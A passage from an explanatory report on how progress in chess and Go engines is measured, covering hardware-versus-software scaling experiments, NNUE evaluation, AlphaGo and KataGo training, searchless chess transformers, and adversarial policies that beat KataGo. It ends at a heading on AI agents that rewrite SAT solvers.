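Rating lists are the longest record of engine strength. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) reports that the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list starts in 1984, when Novag Super Constellation reached a rating of 1631 on a 4 MHz processor. By 2005 Shredder 9, running on a 1200 MHz machine, had passed the best human players, and in 2020 Stockfish 12 led the list on a 3600 MHz machine.

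The Swedish rating list shows the combined progress of programs and computers, because both changed over time. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the top rating rose steadily from 1984 to 2018, with no jump as large as ten years of normal progress. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled about four years. That year the testers moved some programs to a faster computer with eight times as much memory, and a strong new program, Rybka 3, took the lead. Two other rating lists also jumped then, without a hardware change. In a 2013 report quoted by AI Impacts, Katja Grace compared the lists and found that the average program on the Swedish list had gained 120 points, roughly the amount by which the Swedish jump exceeded the others. Hardware probably caused those 120 points and Rybka the rest, but this could not have been determined from the Swedish list alone.

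CCRL, a group of volunteer testers, tries to correct for differences in hardware. Banks (2025), in *The latest CCRL update (29th November 2025)*, explains that its testers adjust the time limits on each machine to match an Intel i7-4770K, a processor from 2013, based on how fast Stockfish 10 runs. A machine twice as fast gets half the time. Differences between engines on such a rating list come mostly from software, although an engine still gets a small advantage if it uses a new processor better than Stockfish 10 does.

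### Old engines with more time

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) tested how much computing an old engine needs to match a current one, a question the AI researcher Paul Christiano had asked. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much time as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well, with an uncertainty range of 30 to 35 times.

Hippke also estimates how much hardware contributed. Hippke chose a good processor under $1,000 from each year, and Stockfish ran about eight times as fast on the newer one. With eight times as much time, Stockfish 3 gained 189 Elo. Stockfish 13 is 379 Elo ahead of Stockfish 3 on the CCRL list but 631 ahead in the developers' own tests, where versions of Stockfish play each other. Hardware therefore accounts for 50% of the gap on the CCRL list and 30% in the developers' tests, and Hippke credits software with the remaining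 50% to 70%.

The two factors can also be compared without Elo. The software factor of 32 is five doublings and the hardware factor of 8 is three, so software accounts for five of the eight doublings, or about 63%. This assumes that hardware and software can substitute for each other at a constant rate, and the Stockfish 8 experiment below shows that they can't. The hardware factor is also slightly too high, because it compares the processors with all their cores working, and an engine gains less from eight cores (179 Elo in the developers' tests) than from eight times as long on one core (218 Elo).

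Other people have estimated the same factor for different engines and years:

| Old engine | New engine | Years apart | Extra time the old engine needs | Months per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A 2004 engine | A 2014 engine on a phone | 10 | more than 50 times | under 22 |
| Stockfish 3 | Stockfish 13 | 8 | 32 times | 19 |
| Stockfish 2 | Stockfish 14.1 or later | 11 | about 400 times | 15 |
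| Stockfish 14 | Stockfish 17, 10-second games | 3 | about 6 times | 15 |
| Stockfish 14 | Stockfish 17, one-minute games | 3 | about 16 times | 10 |

The phone result comes from a match that Regan describes, in which the older engine had hardware fifty times faster and still lost badly. The figure of 400 comes from a developer who writes as Vondele. Uski (2022) posted it on a chess forum in *Software vs hardware*. Vondele added that the best processors had become about ten times faster over the same years, for a total of 4,000, but gave no details of any test. These factors are not strictly comparable, since the time limits and methods differ. Even so, the software has doubled its efficiency every ten to 22 months, while the processors in Hippke's and Vondele's comparisons took about 32 and 40 months to double in speed.

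Processors improved slowly in that period, which people replying to Uski blamed on weak competition and Intel's long delay in moving to a new manufacturing process. Srdja Matovic argued in another reply that hardware and software progress can't be fully separated, because recent versions of Stockfish evaluate positions with a neural network that depends on newer processor instructions. Fichte's team suspected a similar link between SAT solvers and large caches.

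### Rebel 6 and its 1,000 defeats

Hippke had wanted to test a much older engine. He and Christiano thought of Fritz, a leading program of the 1990s, but versions before 2001 use their own protocol and don't work with modern testing software. Hippke chose Rebel 6 instead because its author, Ed Schröder, had adapted it to the current protocol. Rebel lost all 1,000 games in an overnight match against Stockfish on the same machine.

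This result gives only a lower limit on how far behind Rebel is. On the Swedish list, Rebel 6 on a 90 MHz Pentium is 1,129 points below Stockfish 13. By the Elo formula, an engine that far behind scores about 0.15%, or three draws in 1,000 games. (Hippke expected one draw in 2,199 games, which doesn't follow from the formula.) When three draws are expected, the chance of getting none is about one in 20. So Rebel was probably at least 1,100 points behind even on a modern processor, though the formula is least reliable for gaps this large.

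To find out how much time Rebel needs to catch up, someone would have to keep increasing its time until it began to score points. Nobody seems to have published such a test, so the measured factors for old engines cover about a decade at most. Fichte and colleagues also had trouble finding old SAT solvers that still ran, but they could count the formulas those solvers solved.

### New engines with less time

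Slowing down a modern engine is easier. In 2020 Hippke tested Stockfish 8, from 2016, with as little computing as a 1990s machine would have allowed, and in 2021 repeated the test with better data on the speed of old computers. Stockfish 8 has a CCRL rating of 3302 when it searches about 17.5 million positions per move. Hippke played it against a copy with half the time, then played that copy against one with half as much again, and so on:

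| Positions per move | Rating | Elo lost in the halving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17.5 million | 3302 | |
| 8.7 million | 3288 | 14 |
| 4.4 million | 3268 | 20 |
| 2.2 million | 3240 | 28 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 35 |
| 546,000 | 3097 | 108 |
| 273,000 | 3030 | 67 |
| 137,000 | 2977 | 53 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 175 |
| 34,000 | 2716 | 86 |
| 17,000 | 2439 | 277 |
| 8,500 | 2238 | 201 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 335 |

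The losses don't rise smoothly, and single steps are unreliable, particularly near the top, where a difference of 14 Elo over 100 games is well within the error. Hippke played up to 1,000 games per step in the lower half. It is still clear overall that halving the search lowers the engine's rating very little when it has plenty of time, and by several hundred points when it has almost none.

Garry Kasparov, the world champion whom IBM's Deep Blue beat in 1997, had a rating of about 2860. Stockfish 8 passes that level at fewer than 100,000 positions per move, whereas Deep Blue searched 200 million positions per second. The comparison is rough, because CCRL ratings aren't on the human scale. Hippke concludes that a 1997 home computer could have played at Kasparov's level with the right program, about ten years before home computers did. In 2020, using a cruder conversion of old processor speeds,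 he had estimated 1994.

Hippke says the match between positions per second and years could be wrong by a factor of a few. He had to recompile Stockfish for older processors without adapting it to them, so a careful programmer could have made it run faster on the old machines. Limited memory probably matters less. In the developers' one-minute games, cutting the table of stored positions from 64 megabytes to 16 made no measurable difference, and cutting it to one megabyte lowered the engine's rating by 48 Elo.

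The point at which gains from extra computing time shrink also depends on the engine. Hippke added data for Houdini 3, an engine from 2013, in the discussion under the post. Chess programmers often say that each doubling of time is worth about 70 Elo. Houdini's gain per doubling fell below 70 Elo at about 4 million positions per move, and Stockfish 8's did so at about 1 million.

People have argued about diminishing returns from deeper search since the early days of computer chess. Ken Thompson found around 1980 that his program Belle gained about 200 Elo for each extra half-move of depth, and a follow-up with Joe Condon found smaller gains beyond depth seven. Regan recounts that Hans Berliner and colleagues wrote in 1990 that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. The team behind Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, projected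 that 14 or 15 half-moves of basic search would give a rating of 3400. Deep Blue's strength fell between the two forecasts.

### Why the direction of the comparison matters

Christiano used Hippke's data to compare a modern engine with Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995. He estimated that modern algorithms would have cut the computing cost of winning that title by a factor of about 50, while modern hardware running the old algorithms would have cut it by a factor of far more than 1,000. By this measure, hardware matters several times as much as software.

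But he also pointed out that the answer changes if the goal is the playing strength of 2015 instead of 1995. Old algorithms can hardly reach the 2015 level however much computing they get, so software looks far more important.

The Stockfish 8 curve shows how this can happen. Suppose a new engine is 400 Elo better than an old one at the same speed, and both follow a curve of this shape. At the slow end, where one doubling of computing is worth 335 Elo, the old engine needs about 2.5 times as much computing to gain 400 Elo. At the fast end, gaining the last 400 points takes more than seven doublings, or about 170 times as much computing. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore nearly 70 times larger at the fast end, although the Elo gap between the engines is the same.

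Software progress can therefore be equivalent to a factor of 50 or a factor of 400 in computing, depending on the strength of play. Christiano's question was about the past. If a project in 1995 had obtained twenty years of software progress, its advantage over rivals would have been equivalent to 50 times as much computing, which is large but less than twenty years of hardware progress would have given it. He noted that the ratio would be much more extreme in a comparison with Deep Blue, which used far more computing than Fritz. He deliberately chose Stockfish 8 because later versions have a neural evaluation that itself takes a great deal of computing to train.

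The order in which software and hardware get credit caused a similar problem in the SAT experiment. In chess, however, researchers can measure the curve, so they can state the playing strength at which a factor holds.

### Sixty years of strength against computing power

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019, a period in which the programs' computing power grew by a factor of about 100 million. Ten times as much computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, or about 73 per doubling. Deep Blue's designers had assumed a similar gain of 200 points per tenfold increase. Across 104 Go programs, a tenfold increase was associated with 246 more Elo points.

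They also report that computing power can explain 88% of the variation in strength in chess and 49% in Go, and they attribute the rest to other causes, such as better algorithms. But the method can't separate the effects of hardware and software, so the 88% doesn't show that hardware caused nearly all the progress in chess. Suppose computing power doubles every two years and each doubling adds 40 Elo, while better software adds another 20 Elo a year. A graph of strength against doublings would be a straight line with a slope of 80 Elo per doubling, so computing power would appear to explain 100% of the progress, even though software caused half of it.

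Thompson and colleagues defend reading the relationship as causal because experiments in these fields show that more computing improves results. Every halving of computing in Hippke's chess experiment did reduce playing strength, but that doesn't establish that computing accounts for 88% of the progress. Cutting Stockfish 8's computing by a factor of ten lowers its rating by only about 70 Elo at the top of its curve and by more than 800 at the bottom, so a single slope of 242 is an average over sixty years of machines and programs.

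The ratings add some uncertainty. Chess programs up to 2006 were rated on games against humans, and later ones on games against other computers, because humans could no longer compete with them. For Go, Thompson's team estimated each program's strength from the rank of its human opponent and the number of handicap stones, then converted ranks to Elo. Their fitted line is typically off by about 400 points for Go programs, compared with 180 for chess programs. Some of that scatter comes from new algorithms such as Monte Carlo tree search, which arrived in 2006 and greatly improved Go programs. Such jumps appear in the regression as unexplained variation.

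### What an Elo gain means near the top

The measured improvement between two versions of an engine can vary greatly with the opponents, the starting positions and the time allowed. The rating gap between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 is much larger in the developers' own tests than on the CCRL list. This is probably because two versions of one program evaluate most positions similarly, so the one that searches slightly deeper wins more often than it would against an unrelated engine. Adding up the gains measured between successive releases therefore overstates progress against other opponents.

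Draws, by contrast, shrink the measured Elo gap between engines. From the normal starting position, top engines of similar strength draw nearly every game, especially with more time per move. Even a convincing match win, with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, corresponds to a lead of only about 60 Elo. Testers therefore use books of openings that give one side an advantage, and the choice of book changes the result. Using three different books, the developers measured the gap between Stockfish 7 and Stockfish 15 at 555, 628 and 661 Elo.

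To get around this, they also compare game pairs. If an engine wins $w_2$ pairs by 2–0 and $w_1$ pairs by 1½–½, and loses $l_2$ and $l_1$ pairs by the same scores, its normalised game-pair Elo is

$$100 \log_{10} \frac{2w_2 + w_1}{2l_2 + l_1}$$

Game-pair Elo leaves out tied pairs. In one-minute games, Stockfish 17's lead over Stockfish 14 in ordinary Elo was 164 with an unbalanced opening book and 72 with a balanced one. In game-pair Elo, the leads were 221 and 205. Most of the difference between the two ordinary Elo figures came from draws.

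Time-handicap matches don't need Elo, because testers look only for how much extra time the old version needs to score evenly against the new one. The answer depends on how fast the games are. In the table above, Stockfish 14 needs about 6 times as much time in 10-second games and 16 times as much in one-minute games. The developers measured the first figure directly but had to extrapolate the second, because Stockfish 14 was still losing with eight times as much time, the largest handicap in their data.

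Hippke's factor of 32 comes only from games of 30 seconds or less. He strongly assumed that it would hold for longer games, but if older versions gain less from extra time when they already have plenty, as Stockfish 14 did, the true factor for slow games is larger. Elo differences between versions don't always shrink in longer games, though chess programmers often expect them to. In the developers' tests, Stockfish 9 gained 58 Elo over Stockfish 8 in 10-second games and 69 in one-minute games, while Stockfish 10 gained 71 and 66 over Stockfish 9.

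Computer Chess Index (2026) rates Stockfish versions on one machine at three time limits, starting from an ordinary balanced opening book. Here are its figures beside the gains that the developers announced for Stockfish 15, Stockfish 16, Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 18, each over the release before:

| Version | Announced Elo gain | Game pairs won for each one lost | Gain in Computer Chess Index, shortest to longest games |
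| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 36 | 9 | 52, 49, 36 |
| 16 | up to 50 | up to 12 | 54, 2, 22 |
| 17 | up to 46 | up to 4.5 | 7, 10, 17 |
| 18 | up to 46 | 4 | 31, 10, 27 |

The announced gains from version 16 to 18 total as much as 92 Elo, while the independently measured gains total 20 to 44. Some of the smaller gains are probably noise. The tests also use different openings, and balanced openings make it harder for a stronger engine to win.

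Stockfish 19, the latest version, is up to 44 Elo stronger than Stockfish 18 and wins more than three times as many game pairs as it loses. The developers released it on 5 September 2026, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026). Next Chess Move's testers play 20,000 games between each new build and an old version. A time factor is easier to interpret than these ratings for someone who uses an engine to analyse games. When Stockfish 17 came out, the developers said that users upgrading from version 14 could analyse at least six times as fast at about the same quality.

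## Chess and Go: separating search from learned evaluation

The factor of 32 between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 combines eight years of better search and better evaluation. To separate them, an experimenter has to change one and keep the other the same, either by giving the same search two different evaluations or by making a network that normally works with a search choose moves alone. Researchers have done both, but the results are harder to interpret than they look because a modern evaluation is trained on positions that a search has already analysed.

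### The same search with a new evaluation

Until August 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions with a formula that people wrote and tuned by hand. It then switched to a small neural network of a type called NNUE (the reversed initials of "efficiently updatable neural network"), which Yu Nasu introduced in 2018 for shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. Stockfish evaluates millions of positions per second on ordinary processors, so a large network would slow it down too much. NNUE is fast because most of the computation for one position can be reused for the next.

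*Stockfish NNUE*, a page from the Chessprogramming Wiki, describes the first version of the network. Each input stands for a combination such as "my king is on e1 and there is a white knight on g1". With 64 squares for the king, 64 for the other piece and ten kinds of piece besides kings, there are 40,960 combinations. Another 64 inputs are left over from shogi. An input is 1 if its combination is on the board and 0 otherwise. A position has at most 30 pieces besides the kings, so at most 30 inputs are 1. Each input has a list of 256 weights, and the first layer adds up the lists of the inputs that are 1. The network does this twice, once for each king.

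When White moves the knight from g1 to f3, the engine updates each king's total by subtracting the list for the knight on g1 and adding the list for the knight on f3. This takes 512 additions and subtractions per king, whereas adding up 30 lists again would take 7,680. When the search takes the move back, the engine reverses the change. It has to rebuild a total only when a king moves, and then only for that king. The first layer has 10.5 million weights, but the engine uses only a tiny fraction of them after each move. The remaining layers need 17,440 multiplications of small whole numbers, and modern processors can do many of these at once.

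The neural network roughly halved Stockfish's search speed, but the new version still beat the old one. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that it scored 63%, a lead of 92.8 Elo, in 60,000 games with 10 seconds per player plus 0.1 seconds per move. In 40,000 games with twice as much time and eight processor threads, it led by 89.5 Elo. The shogi programmer Motohiro Isozaki had predicted a gain of about 100 Elo almost a year earlier.

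Stockfish gains 218 Elo from eight times as much time, or about 73 per doubling. At that rate, the network's gain of 93 Elo is equivalent to about 2.4 times as much time. The network achieved this gain at half the speed, so at an equal number of positions it would have been worth roughly 165 Elo. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of 2.4 is about a quarter of the factor of 32 between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13. This is a rough estimate, and the other three quarters combine better search with better handwritten evaluation, later networks and retuning. Nobody seems to have published a test that separates their effects.

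Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against Stockfish 11. The developers credit both the network and the accompanying tuning of the whole engine. By August 2023, when they deleted the handwritten evaluation, the engine was about 250 Elo weaker with it than with the network, according to documentation quoted in the forum post *SF wiki exploration*. Part of the increase from 93 to 250 Elo came from better networks. But the developers had also spent three years tuning the search to work with a network, so the handwritten evaluation probably performed worse in that search than it would have in one designed for it.

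### Monte Carlo tree search

Go was much harder for programs than chess. A player can have more than 200 legal moves, and the value of a stone depends on whether its group will survive, which may not be clear until dozens of moves later. Early programs such as GNU Go relied on handwritten patterns and local calculation and remained far weaker than professionals.

The 2006 jump came from Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom used in his program Crazy Stone. The program evaluates a position by playing many partly random games from it to the end, where the rules determine the winner, and uses the share of games won as the position's value. It then plays more games through the moves that have done best so far. This counts as an evaluation gain because it gave programs a usable estimate of who is ahead, but the estimate comes entirely from playing out moves, which is search.

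Later programs kept the tree and replaced the random games with neural networks. A policy network estimates how likely each move is to be good, and a value network estimates who will win. Each pass through the tree, called a playout, starts at the current position and repeatedly chooses the move with the highest score until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet. The networks evaluate that position, and the program updates the average value of every move along the path. For the Go program KataGo, Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the score of a move c as

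$$V(c) + 1.1 \, P(c) \, \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N(c)}$$

where V(c) is the average value of the playouts through c, P(c) is the policy network's estimate for it, N(c) is the number of playouts through c and N is the number through all the moves in that position. Suppose a position has three moves and the program has done 100 playouts:

| Move | P | Playouts | V | Second term | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
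| A | 0.6 | 80 | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.3 | 19 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

The next playout goes through C. It has the worst average, but the program has tried it only once. If this playout gives a value of 0.20, C's average falls to 0.25 and its score to about 0.62, so the playout after that goes through B. A move with a low P gets few playouts unless those playouts give high values. When time runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most playouts.

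Alpha-beta search scores a position by its best reply instead of an average, and Stockfish combines it with a fast evaluation of many positions. Stockfish 18 can search over 500 million positions per second on the fastest hardware. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did about 1,600 playouts in 0.4 seconds, or 4,000 per second. The games and machines differ, but the gap shows how much more AlphaGo Zero relied on each evaluation.

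### From AlphaGo to KataGo

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, rated DeepMind's programs in a tournament with five seconds per move. GPUs are graphics processors, and TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks:

| Program | Best-known result | Hardware in the tournament | Elo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat the European champion in October 2015 | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
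| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, no search | | | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Fan's policy network first learned to predict human moves, and its value network learned from games that the policy network played against itself. AlphaGo Zero used no human games (DeepMind, 2017). Its network started with random weights and played against itself, with a tree search choosing every move. Training then moved the network's policy closer to the search's distribution of playouts and its value closer to the game's result. The improved network made the search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from.

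AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training, and after 72 hours it beat it 100–0 in a match. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. That network was better at predicting professional moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

"Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge", the AlphaGo Zero paper, tested network design by training four networks on the same self-play games and combining each with the same search algorithm. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of network with a residual network, a deeper design with shortcuts between layers, added over 600 Elo. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more, partly because one network takes less computing than two. Because the games and search algorithm were held fixed, these are evaluation gains that more search in training can't explain.

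Removing the search lowered AlphaGo Zero's rating by 2,130 Elo. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 210,000 against the full program, which is too few to measure the gap directly, so the rating depends on games against opponents of intermediate strength. The network alone, choosing moves without looking ahead, was only 89 points weaker than AlphaGo Fan, which used search and 176 GPUs and had beaten the European champion two years earlier.

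Training such a network took a lot of computation. DeepMind's main Go run for AlphaZero, the successor that also learned chess and shogi, took about 41 TPU-years. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's version, took about 74 GPU-years. David Wu's KataGo was stronger than ELF after 19 days on about 27 GPUs, or 1.4 GPU-years, about a fiftieth as much. KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF with 1,600 playouts per move for each side.

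Wu measured what each technique contributed by training KataGo for about two days without it and comparing the result with the full version:

| Technique | Extra training needed without it |
| --- | --- |
| Predicting the final score and the owner of each point | 1.65 times |
| Global pooling, which gives every part of the network information about the whole board | 1.60 times |
| Inputs and small optimisations specific to Go | 1.55 times |
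| Varying the length of searches | 1.37 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 times |
| Forcing the search to try unusual moves, then leaving the bad ones out of the training data | 1.25 times |

For example, suppose a Go player loses because of one badly judged corner. A network trained only on the result gets no direct signal that the corner was the cause. If it also predicts who will own each point, its largest errors are in that corner, and training can correct them directly.

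A self-play game contains hundreds of moves that the policy can learn from, but only one result for the value. Training the value therefore takes many games, which short searches make possible, while training the policy takes long searches. KataGo used both. After the first two days, its searches stopped at 1,000 positions on a random quarter of moves and at 200 on the rest, an average of 400. This let it play about 2.5 times as many games as it could have with long searches only, while the long searches still received over 60% of the computing.

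The product of the six factors is about 9, far below 50. Wu thinks 9 is an underestimate, because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended, and that differences in implementation explain some of the remaining gap. The factors may also change from game to game. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) takes KataGo as its closest practical model but says that Go and chess need not favour the same balance between playing more games and searching more positions.

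A handicap match would not have shown most of this progress. KataGo led ELF by only 69 Elo in the 1,600-playout match, but it needed only about one-fiftieth of the training computation to match ELF's strength.

### Chess networks that play without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, asked how well a network could play chess without searching during the game. They had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position from 10 million games on the chess site Lichess, spending a twentieth of a second on each move. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken about 24 years without parallel processing. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the scores.

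The largest model, with 270 million parameters, scores every legal move and plays the best one, so playing "without search" still takes about 30 network evaluations per move. The model reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level on that site, and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles.

Against other programs on Lichess, however, its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that human and bot ratings may not be comparable, that humans resign lost positions while bots play on, and that bots punish the model's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The model also had help from Stockfish in overwhelmingly won positions, where it sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. When its top five moves all had a score above 99% and Stockfish agreed, it played Stockfish's choice.

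The paper also compares AlphaZero with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that follows AlphaZero's method, in a tournament with the same opponents. The ratings are on a separate scale from the human ones:

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | 400 playouts per move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

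This comparison resembles the time-leap experiment for SAT solvers if the value network alone is the starting point. Adding search to AlphaZero gains 478 Elo, and switching to Leela's network without search gains 426. Doing both gains 866, close to the sum of the two, so it hardly matters which change is credited first. Search accounts for 440 to 478 points and the better network for 388 to 426, a clearer split than in the SAT experiment.

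The share of the gain credited to search still depends on the starting point. If we start from the policy network alone, search accounts for between 566 and 693 of 1,081 points. The value network has to evaluate the position after every legal move, so using it is already a search one half-move deep. Leela's network was also newer and a different size, and 400 playouts don't take the same amount of compute with the two networks.

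The transformer was rated 2,299 in the same tournament, about equal to Leela's policy network but 412 points below the version of Stockfish that had scored its training positions. Ruoss's team write that a model trained this way is unlikely to do much better than the engine it learned from. Self-play doesn't have this limit, because the search that provides the training targets improves with the network.

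A deep network may also do something like a search internally. In a test with models of equal size, puzzle accuracy was 55% with two layers, 80% with eight and 81% with 16, with no further improvement at 32. Ruoss's team suggest that successive layers may carry out the steps of an iterative computation, but these results can't show whether they do.

Leela's team has since built stronger networks. *Amortized Planning* acknowledges that the chess-specific transformers in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) beat its own similarly sized models using less computation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies one of Leela's networks, BT4, and describes its policy as grandmaster-level without search. The paper's match is weak evidence for this, because BT4 won 5–0 against a player rated just over 2100, and a player rated only 200 points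 higher than that opponent could win all five games up to about a quarter of the time.

*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) used Stockfish 17 to train another searchless model, mainly to test how it handles unfamiliar kinds of positions. In April 2026, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) still gave the 2895 Lichess rating from 2024 as its example of searchless strength. It lists Stockfish at 3652 and Leela with search at 3444 on the CCRL scale, which isn't directly comparable with Lichess ratings. Few humans can match the strongest searchless networks, but engines with search remain far stronger.

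### Exchanging training for search

If a better network and a longer search both make a program stronger, it should be possible to substitute one for the other. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which two players place stones on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect their own two sides. Hex has simple rules and works on boards of any size. The program MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9 × 9, so Jones could measure how far each agent was from perfect play.

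Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and saved 2,800 versions during training. Each version played 1,024 games against every other version in its comparison, for a total of about 700 million games. Ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo until play was close to perfect. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the training compute needed for perfect play by seven.

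Jones then varied the size of the search on the 9 × 9 board while keeping the trained networks the same. For every tenfold increase in training, the agent could do about 15 times less search and play equally well. For example, if an agent with one hour of training searches 225 positions per move, an agent with ten hours could match it by searching 15, and an agent with 100 hours could match it by searching one, which means playing directly from the network. Training beyond that point can make the agent stronger but can't reduce the search any further.

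Training longer in order to search less saves computing time only if the agent plays enough moves. If the network stays the same size and the computer evaluates 10,000 positions per second, going from one hour of training to ten takes 32,400 extra seconds and saves 0.021 seconds of search per move. The agent would have to play about 1.5 million moves to make up the extra training time. For a single match, searching 15 times as much would take far less time than the extra training.

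Jones had expected computation during play to be worth much less than computation during training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. He suggests this is because a search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve the network for all positions.

The 10-to-15 exchange rate comes from one small game, Hex. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar gains from training in Connect Four and Pentago, so the smooth relationship between training and strength isn't limited to Hex. The exchange rate may still differ in other games. Nobody knows what perfect play looks like in chess or Go, and today's engines train far more and search far longer than Jones's agents did.

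### Evaluations that contain earlier searches

When AlphaGo Zero plays without search, it still uses a network trained on 29 million games in which a search chose every move. Its 3,055 Elo is therefore partly a result of that earlier searching. Likewise, the chess transformer doesn't search, but its weights approximately summarize 24 years of searching by Stockfish.

Stockfish's network also depends on search. The first version learned from millions of positions that the engine had scored with a search of moderate depth, and one or a few people could train a good network within days. The evaluation in Stockfish 14 improved with help from the Leela team, and Stockfish 16 still used Leela's data. For Stockfish 19, the developers used hundreds of billions of positions and rescored them all with a strong Leela network. Leela's networks had learned from games played with tree search, so part of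 the gain in Stockfish's evaluation comes from another engine's search. Better training data is thus a third source of progress, besides search and network design, but it is poorly documented. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024) found only vague advice on how to make good training sets and no explanation of why the usual methods work.

A handicap match counts only the time each engine uses during the game, which for AlphaGo Zero leaves out almost all of the computing behind its gain. Its three-day training run produced 4.9 million games with about 0.4 seconds of search per move. At 200 moves per game, that is over 12 years of search for one copy of the program. Its 100 games against AlphaGo Lee, with a limit of two hours per player, could take only a few weeks in total, even if both players used all their time.

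How much training compute matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. Stockfish's many users share one trained network, so for someone analysing a game, the training compute per move is close to zero and the handicap factor is the right measure. Training compute counts in full for a project that has to produce its own network, or for Christiano's question about what modern software would have been worth in 1995.

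Some evaluation gains, however, do not come from search. AlphaGo Fan's networks learned from human moves and from games played without a tree search. In Silver's experiment, better network designs gained over 1,000 Elo from the same training games, and in Wu's, global pooling cut the amount of training needed by more than a third. These improvements let a program gain more strength from the searches it has already done. The evidence therefore best supports a division into three parts: search during play, search during training, and how efficiently the network learns from the training search. Published experiments measure search during play well and learning efficiency reasonably well, but comparisons between engines rarely include search during training, even when it uses the most computation.

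### Beating superhuman Go programs

All the ratings so far come from games in which both sides were trying to play well. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a different kind of opponent, a program trained specifically to beat KataGo. Its most successful attack involves a group of stones that forms a closed ring. KataGo's network tends to rate the ring as safe even while the attacker is surrounding it, and KataGo defends too late.

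The attack worked even when KataGo used up to 10 million playouts per move, thousands of times the 800 that AlphaZero used in training. Extra search helped so little partly because the formula for choosing playouts relies on the same network to estimate which moves deserve attention and to value the positions they lead to. If the network rates the ring as safe in nearly every line, the moves that would save it look pointless, and the search spends few playouts on them. To find those moves, the search has to reach positions where the network rates the ring as in danger, and these may be many moves away.

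A strong Go player who co-wrote the paper learned the attack and used it without computer help to beat several superhuman programs convincingly. If a program is rated 1,000 points above a person, the Elo formula gives the person about one win in 317 games. The formula fails here because it assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C even more often. Jones points out that this is false for some games, such as rock-paper-scissors. KataGo can beat the best professionals and still lose to a weaker player who knows the attack.

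KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attacks to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested this defense. The researchers retrained an earlier attacker against KataGo's December 2023 network, and it won 65% of games when KataGo had 4,096 playouts per move. In February 2024 the developers added positions from two more attackers. The researchers retrained the attacker again, and the new version won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even when KataGo had 65,536 playouts per move.

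The new attackers build rings with other shapes, and the last one uses a larger ring than the original. They win less often than the original attack did against an undefended KataGo, so the extra training made the attacks harder. But humans can easily play these positions correctly, and several rounds of training had taught KataGo to handle particular rings but not to tell in general when a ring is alive.

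Few of the usual tests for engine progress would detect such a weakness. Developers mainly test a new version against older versions and other engines, which may share the weakness and don't search for it. The time-handicap factors for Stockfish and the Elo gains for Go programs describe play against ordinary opponents, so they can rise for years while a simple strategy that beats the program remains undiscovered. Attackers don't need a stronger program, because they can train against a fixed copy of KataGo until they find a way to win.

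## AI systems that rewrite SAT solvers, and how their answers are checked

People wrote the code for nearly every solver and engine described so far, including the SAT competition winners up to 2024. Since then, several teams have let language models do part of the work. Many of these teams use agents, which are language models that can edit files, run programs and read the results. SAT solving suits agents because a computer can time a modified solver on hundreds of problems without human help, and a small program can check the solver's answers. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model proposes a change, a script compiles the new solver and runs it on test problems, and the model uses the results to propose the next change.

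### SATLUTION

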